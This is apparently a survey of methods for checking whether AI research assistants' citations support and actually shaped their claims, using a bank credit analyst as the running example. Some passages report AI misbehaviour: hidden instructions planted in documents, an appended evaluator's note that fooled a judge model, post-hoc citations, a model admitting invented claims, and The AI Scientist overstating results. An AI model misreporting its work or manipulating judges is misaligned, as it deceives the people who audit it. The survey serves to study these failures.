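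A supported claim can also be false. Ben Avraham and colleagues prepared 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a matching citation. As they replaced true claims with false ones, the benchmark's citation score did not change. The analyst has the same problem if the prospectus gives a limit of 10% but the supplement has since raised it.

### Which agent introduced the error

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher combines the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Facts and citations can get lost each time one agent passes text to another. To find which agent introduced an error, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with the text that agent had received, not with the original web pages.

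For each sentence, a language model extracts every passage in the agent's input that supports it. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination. If they fully support it only when passages without citations are included, the error is reliance on uncited input. Otherwise, the software checks whether the sentence's own citations are missing or incomplete. When a faulty sentence in the final report passes these tests, the software traces the supporting passages to the agent that wrote them and tests that agent in the same way.

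The table shows the results for AI-Q on 20 tasks.

| Agent | Its sentences with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |

The researcher agent made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but the tracing attributed far fewer errors to it. Not everything an agent writes reaches the final report. The tracing also works backward from the report and stops at the first agent that fails the test, so it misses earlier mistakes that contributed to the same sentence. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors.

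TrajectoryKit, which runs a smaller model at every stage, failed differently, with hallucinations making up 95% of its errors. Its orchestrator often invented a statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's citation recall was 7.1%.

Summaries of a single page had far fewer mistakes than summaries of several pages. In a third system, MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sentences in single-page summaries had a mistake. The figure was 62.0% for AI-Q's searcher, which combined all the pages from one search, although the two systems also use different models.

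Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the cited pages. AI-Q's citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and its precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so confirming the improvement would take a larger test. The error labels are also uncertain, because the automatic method agreed with human annotators on only 38 of 50 sentences.

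### Whether a source changed the answer

Unlike checking support, measuring influence requires running the model again. Leave-one-out removal, the method that also measures the effect of single words, deletes one source and records how much less likely the original answer becomes:

Δᵢ = ln p(answer | all sources) − ln p(answer | all sources except i)

This takes one extra run per source and, as with redundant words, can miss the effect of sources that repeat each other.

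Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sources at once. Their method keeps or drops each sentence at random, records the probability p of the original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the effect of any selection:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ measures the source's influence. The constant b gives the log-odds of the answer with no sources. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights, so most become zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

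In an invented example, b is −3, the prospectus has a weight of 4 and a fact sheet that gives the same limit has a weight of 2. The answer "10%" then has a probability of 0.95 with both documents, 0.27 without the prospectus, 0.73 without the fact sheet and 0.05 without either. If b were 3 and both weights were zero, the model would give the same answer without any documents, which would suggest that the answer came from memory. Two sources that repeat each other both receive some weight, because many of the random selections contain only one of them.

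ContextCite did at least as well as leave-one-out and three other methods in tests on two small open models. When an attacker had hidden instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It can also help explain a wrong answer. If the model misread a sentence, no passage supports the claim, but the misread sentence should still have a large weight. However, the method needs the probability of a given answer, and many commercial interfaces do not return it.

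Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, also lacked these probabilities, so they compared texts instead. They removed one document, had the model answer again, and calculated

φ = 0.8 Δa + 0.2 Δc

where Δa measures how far the wording of the answer changed and Δc how far the list of citations changed, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A document counts as influential if its score reaches the median for that question, with a minimum to rule out cases where nothing changed. Each document then gets one of four verdicts.

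| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

The paper works through one case, in which a model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Given ten documents, the model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two that the benchmark lists as evidence. The removal test rated one of these as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. Of the eight uncited documents, it rated seven as influential and one as having low influence.

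This is weak evidence that seven uncited documents shaped the answer. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the two documents below the threshold must have scored at least 0.65, meaning that removing either one changed more than half of the wording. But a different answer and the same answer in other words can get the same score. "Hallucinated citation" is also a misleading label for a real document that contains the right evidence.

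Faizan and Alharthi measured influence only in individual examples. They switched off the removal test for their main run of 7,405 questions because it would have required about 11 generations per question, so that run didn't measure how common uncited influence is. Answer accuracy in the run was 53.5%, and the average score for citing the expected documents was 71.6%.

### Answers from memory with a citation attached

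A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can name the capital without using a source, then cite a passage that happens to mention Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. If the passage also states the fact, a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong.

They tested for it with the 104-billion-parameter model Command R+. After the model had answered a question, they copied a few words from its answer into a different passage and asked again. A short phrase without any facts around it is no reason to cite a passage. If the model had originally judged the passage relevant but not cited it, it cited the altered version in 57% of cases.

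*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control with no copied words. One version of the test altered passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages in 79% to 90% of cases with the copied words, but in 100% of cases without them, so the high rate with copied words did not show post-rationalization.

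In the main version of the experiment, the altered passage was one the model had not cited. The model moved its citation to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web pages. Three research agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, so this kind of training had at most a small effect on citations.

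In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a text. It does not prove that the model answered from memory, because the original passage was still available and may have supplied the answer. The added words also come close to stating the claim, which makes citing them more reasonable than it first appears.

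van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a relevant document, such as one saying that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. Changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs.

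The activations at the point where the model writes the answer had less effect than van Dort and Heuss expected. The decision to cite therefore seems partly separate from producing the answer, and seems to depend heavily on whether the document and the question mention the same thing. The evidence comes from one small model and simple questions about single facts.

A bank without access to the model's activations can still test whether the assistant is answering from memory. It could change the limit in a test copy of the prospectus from 10% to 12%, remove any other document that gives the limit, and ask the question again. If the assistant still answers 10% and cites the altered page, the figure did not come from that page.

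### Matches in the training data

A model's stored knowledge comes from its training data, which a few developers publish. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches trillions of training tokens for text identical to parts of a model's output. The tool relies on a suffix array, an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026). Software can find a phrase in the index by repeatedly halving the range left to search, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The tool keeps the longest matches and uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them.

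A small change in wording can hide the source. In the same study of code snippets, the researchers renamed variables before searching for the original. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points lower. Each renamed variable broke the match into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

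Matches may also be concentrated in parts of the output that matter less to the user. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the answers that the open model OLMo-2-32B gave to moral questions. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision was probably also the shortest part, so its low share doesn't show that it was more original than the rest.

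A match shows only that the same words occur in the training data. The model may have learned the fact from other documents that word it differently, and the matching document may be wrong. *TRAK* (2023) addresses the harder problem of finding which training examples cause a model to state a fact. Its test uses facts that a model gets right only after further training on a known set of texts, which limits where the model could have learned them. The most direct check would be to retrain the model without a particular document, but doing this for every answer from a large model would take far too much computation.

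If the credit analyst searched for "at most 10% of its net assets", she would probably find prospectuses from many funds. None of those matches would show whether the limit applies to her fund.

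## Scores computed by checking an output against its sources

The credit analyst's answer comes with two cited paragraphs, so software can compare the answer with them and compute a score. Unlike a score based on token probabilities or repeated answers, this one depends on what the documents contain.

Software first splits the output into claims that can be right or wrong separately. For each claim it collects candidate passages, either the cited ones or the best matches from a search. A judge, which can be a simple program or a model, labels each pair of claim and passage as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The software then combines the labels into a mark on each sentence and a rate for the whole output. Suppose that both cited paragraphs in the example record give the 10% limit:

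| Claim | Prospectus, page 41 | Supplement, page 3 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of net assets per issuer | Supported | Supported | None |
| 90 days to correct a breach | Not addressed | Not addressed | Unsupported |

One of the two claims has support, so the support rate, which some systems call a grounding rate, is 50%. The rate depends on how the software splits the answer into claims. If it divides the first sentence into three claims (the limit applies to each issuer, it is 10%, and it refers to net assets), the rate for the same answer rises to 75%.

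The rule for combining labels matters too. Chaganti used a judge that scores a source in sections and keeps the highest score:

support(claim) = maxⱼ P(supported | claim, passage j)

If the supplement had raised the limit to 15%, this rule would still mark the 10% claim as supported, because page 41 supports it. The rule also fails when a claim is supported only by two passages combined. If a judge wrongly finds support in 2% of irrelevant passages, an unsupported claim checked against 50 of them has a 64% chance of being marked as supported, assuming independent errors.

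Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a more cautious rule in *GauntletScore*. Their company sells a product that uses it. Up to three models answer closed questions about each part of a claim. The score starts at even odds, and each answer multiplies the odds by a limited amount. With an invented limit of 5, two supporting answers would give odds of 25 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. Evidence with a shared origin counts once, and a contradiction counts only if two models find it. A claim holds only if all its parts hold.

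### Three kinds of judge

The simplest check measures the overlap in words or figures between an output and its source. It takes very little computation and works on a copied number, but it can fail to match "one tenth" with "10%". It can also accept "may exceed 10%" when the source has "may not exceed 10%". *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that looked for exact and approximate matches and checked arithmetic. On 2,700 model responses in which people had marked the errors, the program had an AUROC of 0.640. Two language models used as judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.846 and 0.843. Averaging the program's score with either judge's score gave a slightly worse ranking than the judge's score alone.

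Small entailment models, such as MiniCheck and HHEM, predict whether a passage implies a claim, and an organization can run them on its own computers. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports macro-F1 scores for MiniCheck ranging from 72.9% to 91.0% across six sets of claims. Macro-F1 gives the supported and unsupported classes equal weight. Financial claims seem harder to check. In *FISCAL* (2025), the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck judged 58.6% of one set of financial claims correctly, and further training on financial examples raised this only to 62.6%. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a checker for the factual premises of peer reviews, scored 63.0 with the decision model Jev and 54.0 with MiniCheck.

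Two small judges can produce nearly the same support rate while giving different verdicts on many of the claims. Chaganti's main judge rated 51% of 9,226 cited claims as supported and HHEM rated 52%, but their verdicts matched on only 74.9% of the claims. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would match on about half. The support rate also depends on the cutoff. For briefs written from 1,500 characters of each retrieved paper, the main judge's support rate was 67% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 49% with a cutoff of 0.7.

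Large language models can check claims that paraphrase a source or combine several facts from it. *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives a typical instruction, which is to decide whether the document entails the claim "only using the facts in the document". Without that restriction, a model might use information from its training to accept a claim.

### Accuracy, cost and the distortion of support rates

Developers usually compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims and documents from 11 datasets with human labels. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing gives 50%. In November 2026 the best published average was 79.45%. GauntletScore reached 79.51% on all 29,320 test claims, but the difference is well within its margin of error of about one point either way. The leading systems'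 scores varied widely between kinds of text, with around 90% on one set of reasoning steps and about 60% on answers to experts' questions.

Hobbs and Hinson also compared their system with its three component models on the same 2,992 claims. Readers A and B are commercial typed decision models, and Reader C is a large general-purpose model.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
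|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

These error rates distort the support rate that a supervisor sees. If a share r of the claims really has support, and the checker accepts a share k of supported claims and catches a share u of unsupported ones, the reported rate is

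rk + (1 − r)(1 − u)

If 80% of the claims in a long report have support, Reader A would give a support rate of about 78% and Reader C about 68%. Comparing two systems' support rates therefore makes sense only if the same checker produced both.

The marks on individual sentences are often wrong too. Of 1,000 claims in such a report, GauntletScore would flag 295, but only 155 of those would be unsupported. It would also pass 45 unsupported claims. A memo with ten claims, all supported, would have an 85% chance of getting at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. The bank's own error rates could be higher or lower than the benchmark's.

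Splitting an output into smaller parts makes a checker stricter. On news summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries and Reader A caught 21, partly because GauntletScore checked one sentence at a time and could isolate a single wrong detail. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for Reader A. AI agents that reviewed a sample of the errors found that GauntletScore had often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim that included a trivial detail absent from the source.

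False rejections matter most when the true error rate is low. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of faithful summaries, a model that made no errors would be given a 5% error rate. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from Vectara, which developed HHEM, on which the newest models from four leading developers had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing a supplied text. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

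A judge model's price is a weak guide to its balanced accuracy, but it can affect which errors the judge misses. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 benchmark claims.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 claims | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.048 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.93 | 73.8% | 14.1% |

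Astra cost 187 times as much. The difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but the difference in accepted unsupported claims is too large for that. Whether it justifies the price depends on what an accepted error costs the bank. Jev's probabilities also need correcting before anyone relies on them, because 29% of the claims it rated 5% likely to be supported were supported. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text, but fell behind when the verdict required mathematics or logic. Checking whether a memo quotes the limit correctly is the first kind of task, and checking whether a purchase would breach the limit is the second.

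### When judges make the same mistakes

Model judges have biases unrelated to the evidence. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Jev and Microsoft's Decision-1 on choosing the better of two answers. On one test, swapping the order of the answers changed 11% of Jev's verdicts and 16% of Decision-1's. On another, both were 13 to 15 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate. Answer order can't affect a judge that checks one claim at a time, but such a judge could still favor elaborate wording. Judges can also be too literal. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 tended to call claims false if they contained rounded numbers, until the researchers changed the instruction.

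A second judge helps less than its accuracy suggests if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the comparison by Do Rosario and Atef, Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, and Astra accepted 14% of the 198. If their errors had been independent, Astra would have accepted six or seven of the 46 claims that Jev missed, but it accepted 24 (52%). Some of these claims may be ambiguous or have a wrong human label.

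*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same pattern in a different task, grading answers against written criteria. Large-model judges from three companies repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, when about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed on most of those cases.

Neither study had a model check its own writing, but the danger is the same. If the bank's judge shared the assistant's blind spots as closely as Astra shared Jev's, 52 of every 100 unsupported claims would pass, rather than the 14 expected from its overall record. Choosing a judge from another company removes a model's preference for its own text, but the results of Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that many errors would remain. A program that searches page 41 for "10%" can't misread the sentence as a model can, so it is a more independent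 but much weaker check.

### What verifies each signal

A record that includes both a program's check and a model's opinion should show which is which. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) sorts the signals for a financial compliance agent by what makes each one trustworthy. The last column applies the same sorting to the credit analyst's record.

| Verified by | Sarkar's signals | The analyst's record |
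|---|---|---|
| A program | The cited rule exists, the answer has the required format, its words overlap with the source | Page 41 exists and contains "10%" |
| Human labels | The agent passed a task to a person when it should have | Answers scored 0.90 are right 90% of the time |
| A model's judgment | The answer follows a set of written principles | Page 41 establishes the limit |

A signal can keep its name but change category. In Sarkar's version, "grounding" is a program's count of shared words. If a developer replaced the count with an entailment model, "grounding" would become a model's judgment. The new score might be more accurate, but it would also have that model's biases.

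Sarkar's tests are too small to measure how well the system works. A program that blocked uncited answers and required some tasks to go to a person cut unsafe actions from four tasks (33%) to one (8%) in a test of a simple rule-based agent on 12 tasks. Two later runs used a language model on eight tasks, with nominally identical settings. The share of tasks correctly passed to a person was 100% in one run and 50% in the other, apparently a difference of one task. The blocking program never intervened in either run, partly because the model cited a rule in every answer.

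### Systems that route outputs on these scores

Răduță and colleagues, who work at the software company FlowX.AI, designed a system called HALO for extracting data from business documents. It retrieves approved documents, restricts the steps an agent can take, checks the output, withholds doubtful results, logs everything and watches for changes over time. Each extracted field gets a confidence score from four checks that don't involve a language model:

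confidence = 0.30 × exact match + 0.40 × label nearby + 0.15 × valid format + 0.15 × plausible range

In the paper's example, an invoice total of €1,234.56 that appears in the document beside "Total Due" scores 1.00. If two digits are swapped, only the format and range checks pass, and the score is 0.30. A figure copied from the wrong line of the document would score 0.60. The system combines the field scores into a grounding rate and sends documents with poorly supported key fields to a person.

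Răduță and colleagues measured only two parts of this design, the matching program and the model judge, in a simplified version separate from the company's product. They call matching a strong detector for text written from structured records, on which it had an F1 score of 0.776. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that contain an error with the share of erroneous responses that the program flags. But judging by the published figures, about 64% of these responses contained an error, so flagging every response would have scored 0.78.

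The title's "zero hallucination" means that no error reaches the user "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected", not that the model makes no errors. The measurements contradict this claim. Across all tasks, the matching program missed 16% of the erroneous responses. When it withheld the lowest-scoring half of responses, 24% of the rest still contained an error. According to the paper, some errors will escape, at a rate equal to the product of the layers' individual miss rates, but that formula holds only if the layers fail independently. Even in the paper's insurance case study, which uses invented figures, errors fall only from 28% to 8%.

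In *Toward AI epidemiology*, a model judge gives each conclusion three ratings of high, medium or low: the risk if it is wrong, its fit with policy, and the evidence for its stated reasons. If the policy or evidence rating is below high, the system refers the output to an expert for review, whatever the risk rating. Separate ratings can show combinations that a single score could hide. In a hypothetical loan case, refusing an applicant fits the bank's policy, but the credit research doesn't support the stated reason, a short employment history.

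The scheme was tested on 19 invented rheumatology cases, each with three treatment plans, one from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 and one from a board of specialists. A Gemini model rated all 57 plans twice and gave the same rating both times for 84% of plans on policy and 81% on evidence, which measures repeatability rather than accuracy. The risk rating hardly distinguished between plans, because 52 of the 57 were rated "high". Only 42% of the specialists' plans got a high evidence rating, so the review rule would have sent at least 58% of them to an expert, compared with at least 63% of GPT-4's. The Gemini model could use only the supplied guideline, while the specialists often relied on evidence outside it.

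### Combining a claim's origin with the model's confidence

A system could also adjust confidence according to where a claim came from. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, wrote a table of such limits before testing them:

| Origin of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | Decline | Strong hedge | Assert |
| Retrieved document | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Assert |
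| Inferred from another fact | Decline | Strong hedge | Light hedge |
| Told by the user | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Light hedge |

The confidence score was the lower of the average token probability and the agreement among eight further samples. The test used a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in 120 scripted conversations about the capitals and continents of 60 countries. The model could correctly name 45 of the capitals.

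Four of the seven checks that Cochinescu had set in advance failed. Two were calibration checks, one for each confidence signal, which required the system to be better calibrated than a version that asserted everything. Cochinescu had assigned asserted answers a nominal confidence of 0.9, and about 90% of all answers were right, so constant assertion looked almost perfectly calibrated. In the third failed check, the limits on origin cut confident false statements from 3.0% to 1.8%, less than the required two percentage points. The system also failed to reduce self-contradictions by the required margin, because the model was already consistent when it repeated itself.

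A later analysis tested whether more confidently worded answers were more accurate. The AUROC was 0.66 with sample agreement as the only confidence signal and 0.41, worse than chance, with token probability alone. The model gave high probabilities to some wrong capitals, including 0.94 for one that was out of date, and the table's limits allowed it to assert them. Most of the lightly hedged answers were continents that a rule had inferred from the capital. These were nearly always right, but the table never allowed the model to state them firmly. As a result, 80% of asserted answers were correct, compared with 96% of lightly hedged ones.

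Without the limits, token probability had an AUROC of 0.57, which is weak but not inverted. The result for one tiny model and 60 facts may not hold for other models or facts, and resampling the facts instead of the conversations gives a range that includes chance. Still, it shows why a developer should base such limits on the measured accuracy of each kind of claim. Cochinescu based them on the principle that inference deserves less trust than memory, which was wrong for this test.

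### Agreement with the sources is not truth

The benchmark labels behind these accuracy figures record only whether the document supports a claim. Do Rosario and Atef point out that a true claim counts as unsupported if the document doesn't establish it. The specialists' treatment plans lost marks for this reason.

The opposite error, a high score for a wrong answer, is more dangerous because nothing flags it. If the bank's collection lacks the supplement that raised the limit to 15%, the outdated answer "10%" appears word for word beside the right label in the documents and gets HALO's full score of 1.00. Even with better judges, if the documents are out of date for 5% of the bank's questions, about 5% of perfectly supported answers will be wrong.

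Someone can also plant the evidence. A forged supplement with a limit of 25% would give "25%" the same perfect score. Planted text can also influence the judge directly. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, an attack that appended an evaluator's note succeeded against Jev 23.3% of the time, but only 4.9% when Jev judged with a checklist. Limiting how firmly a system can state a claim, based on the claim's origin, can help somewhat. Cochinescu's system accepted 42% of the false corrections that users supplied, mostly about facts it had not yet stored, but its table never allowed it to state a user's claim without a hedge. The bank could apply a similar limit to any document that has no verified issuer or date, or that a later filing replaces. A program can check those properties, but the support score doesn't include them.

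## Whether source records let a supervisor audit an output

A support score still requires the analyst to trust whoever built the checker. Auditing an output means establishing whether a claim in it holds, without access to the model and with much less effort than producing the claim would take. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability for research agents in nearly these terms. Under that definition, a reviewer may use only the output, a structured record of its evidence, and the cited sources. A system fails if the reviewer has to rerun experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs.

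The effort of checking an output is best compared with the effort a person would need to do the same work. A research agent can write a report in minutes, so a human check will rarely take less effort than the machine did. Suppose an analyst would need 20 minutes to find a fund's limit herself. If she can confirm the assistant's answer in two minutes, she can audit it, but if confirming it takes 18 minutes, the assistant has saved her almost nothing.

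### What a reader can check

| Signal | What the reader needs | What the check can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | The cited document | Whether the passage establishes this claim |
| Confidence score | Many outputs with known results | Whether outputs with this score are right as often as it implies |
| OOD alert | The reference set and the detector's rule | Whether this input is as unusual as the alert implies |

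An analyst can check the source record for a single output, but she needs many checked answers to test a confidence score of 0.90.

An out-of-distribution alert also concerns a single input, but an auditor needs more than that input to check it. An auditor who has the bank's test questions and the detector's threshold can recalculate how far a new question is from the tested ones. If the vendor doesn't name a reference set, "unusual input" has no definite meaning, so no evidence could show the alert to be wrong.

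### The argument from grounding

Grounding an answer means basing it on retrieved documents and linking its claims to them. This can make the answer auditable because the reader can open the linked passage and compare it with the claim, without trusting the model. Reading a passage takes much less time than finding it, so she can check the claim quickly. This works for claims that a document can settle, but only under five conditions.

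The reader must be able to open the source. If the assistant cites a rating agency's report and the bank's outside auditor has no subscription, the auditor cannot check what the report contains. Sánchez adds that the reader must also be able to run the software that produced the record. He excluded a leading embedding model from his program because its license forbids commercial use, so a bank's reviewers could not have used it. That requirement seems too strict for the analyst, who can confirm a figure on page 41 without any search software, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the search missed.

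An audit also requires a copy of the source as it was when the system read it, because web pages change and fund companies replace their prospectuses. If page 41 gives a limit of 15% today and the bank kept no copy, nobody can tell whether the assistant misread the page or the company revised it later. A common safeguard is to store the file with a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. A hash does not show that the document was genuine or current when it was stored. The analyst can check the assistant's reading against the stored copy, but still needs the latest filing to assess the fund.

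False claims are especially slow to check when the locator is inexact. If the record names only a 120-page prospectus, a word search may quickly confirm a true claim, but the analyst might have to read the whole document to establish that it does not support a claim. If the locator points to one paragraph, she can check either kind of claim in about a minute.

The passage must then support the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages often don't. Rasheed and colleagues give an example from ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, which planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. If the other conditions for an audit are met, a reader can discover this kind of error by opening the paper, so the output is wrong or poorly supported but can still be audited.

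Rasheed and colleagues blame such errors on the way software searches for evidence. A search that compares embeddings measures how similar two texts are. Similarity is the same in both directions, whereas one text can support another without being supported by it. A paper showing that a treatment works and one showing that it fails can be equally similar to the claim "the treatment works". Rasheed and colleagues conclude that larger models cannot fix this. That seems too strong, because the search only selects candidate papers, and the model that reads them can distinguish a positive result from a negative one, although it sometimes gets this wrong.

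The last condition is that the record shows omitted and conflicting evidence. If it leaves out the supplement that raised the fund's limit, the answer can be wrong even when the other four conditions hold. This failure is the hardest to notice because every link the analyst opens supports the claim.

A record can reduce this risk by listing the documents the system retrieved but did not cite, the collection it searched and the date of the newest document in that collection. It cannot list documents the system never found, but an analyst who knows that funds issue supplements could notice that none are listed.

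### Conclusions that no passage states

Many useful claims combine several sources. For example, answering Sánchez's question of whether a fund may add to a position requires combining several documents, none of which refers to the others, and finding the version of the mandate that was in force on the meeting date.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the mandate limits any one issuer to 10% of net assets. The fund has net assets of $200 million, already holds $17 million of the issuer's debt and wants to buy $4 million more. The position would then be

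(17 + 4) / 200 = 10.5%

so the purchase would breach the limit. A checker that compares the conclusion with one passage at a time would mark it as unsupported.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the assistant took a net asset value of $215 million from an older report, the position would come to 9.8% and the purchase would look acceptable. Every figure would match its cited passage, but the answer would depend on the unstated and mistaken assumption that the older report applies.

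The analyst can audit such a conclusion only if the record includes the calculation and states each linking premise as a claim with its own source. She can then check a few short items and redo the arithmetic. She can test whether the derivation is valid even if the model wrote it after reaching the conclusion.

Each added step can introduce an error. In Sánchez's data room, with the evidence buried, the models correctly answered 92% to 100% of the questions designed to need two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those designed to need five. These figures use his original grading.

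### Citations and receipts

Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which is a pointer the model generates, from a receipt, which is a pointer a third party can verify against a frozen file. Someone with the frozen files but no access to the model should be able to tell which document supported which statement.

A source record needs an openly accessible source, a fixed copy of it and the exact location of the relevant passage. These don't guarantee that the passage supports the claim or that it influenced the output. But they let everyone who checks the record read the same passage, so people who disagree about the claim can refer to the same text.

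Sánchez wants receipts because the person who signs a credit memo, not the model, is accountable for it. A receipt gives that person something to check before signing. This argument is persuasive, but his study does not test whether receipts make answers more accurate or audits faster. The models only had to list the files they had used, so each record covered a whole answer and contained no locators.

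His own evidence also shows how hard the standard is to meet. The transcript in which Fable 5 admitted inventing claims about his paper will not be in the planned public deposit, although reviewers can request it. Other readers can't check his published extract against the original.

### Four measures of auditability

Rasheed and colleagues propose storing the evidence for a report as a graph. Its nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims. A source node holds an excerpt, an address and a time, and a claim node gives the claim's place in the report. Each link has a label: "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" link also has a strength from 0 to 1. They then define four measures:

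| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Cited claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim ÷ all cited pairs |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all conflicts between the sources |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim in a sample |

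Suppose a credit memo contains 40 claims. The analyst can trace 34 of them to a passage, so coverage is 85%, but she has verified that the passages support only 24, or 60% of all the claims. Of the rest, six have no complete trail and ten trace to inadequate evidence. A vendor could accurately advertise "85% of claims traceable" even though 40% of the memo's claims lack verified support.

Soundness cannot replace the second step of this calculation because it counts pairs, not claims. Suppose 14 of the supported claims cite two good passages each and the other ten cite one, which makes 38 good pairs. If the ten unsupported claims cite 12 passages, soundness is 38/50, or 76%. Multiplying this by coverage gives 65%, although the verified share is still 60%. A system could also raise its soundness by adding good citations to claims that already have one. The share of claims verified is therefore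 more useful to a supervisor.

Unsupported claims also take up most of the time. Suppose that checking a linked passage takes three minutes and researching a claim from scratch takes 20. The analyst spends 102 minutes checking the 34 traceable claims and 320 minutes researching the 16 claims that are still unsupported after that, for a total of 422. Researching all 40 claims without the assistant would take 800 minutes, so the source record saves her about half the time. If every claim had a linked passage that supported it, she would need only 120 minutes.

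Contradiction transparency is harder to measure because the evaluator has to know about every conflict, and thirty sources make 435 pairs to compare. The measure also covers only the sources the system retrieved, so a supplement the search missed would not lower the score.

Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path instead of timing experts. This would take almost no work but could mislead, because one link to a 120-page prospectus would count as easier to check than five links to exact sentences.

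*From Fluent to Verifiable* is a perspective paper and does not measure audit effort. It illustrates the other three measures with an example that uses four sources and three claims to address whether retrieval improves accuracy. A system that maps sources directly to claims scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency. A system that records its reasoning steps scores 1.0 on all three. The text describes the 0.25 as one claim out of four, but the example has only three claims. The caption describes it as one valid pair out of four, which fits the definition. The example shows how to calculate the measures but is not evidence that recording reasoning steps improves real reports.

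Rasheed and colleagues' best evidence comes from The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while maintaining accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, yet the resulting paper reported improved training efficiency. The logs recorded the code that had run and its results, but independent evaluators still spent hours working out what had gone wrong. Rasheed and colleagues compare this to the effort of doing the original research.

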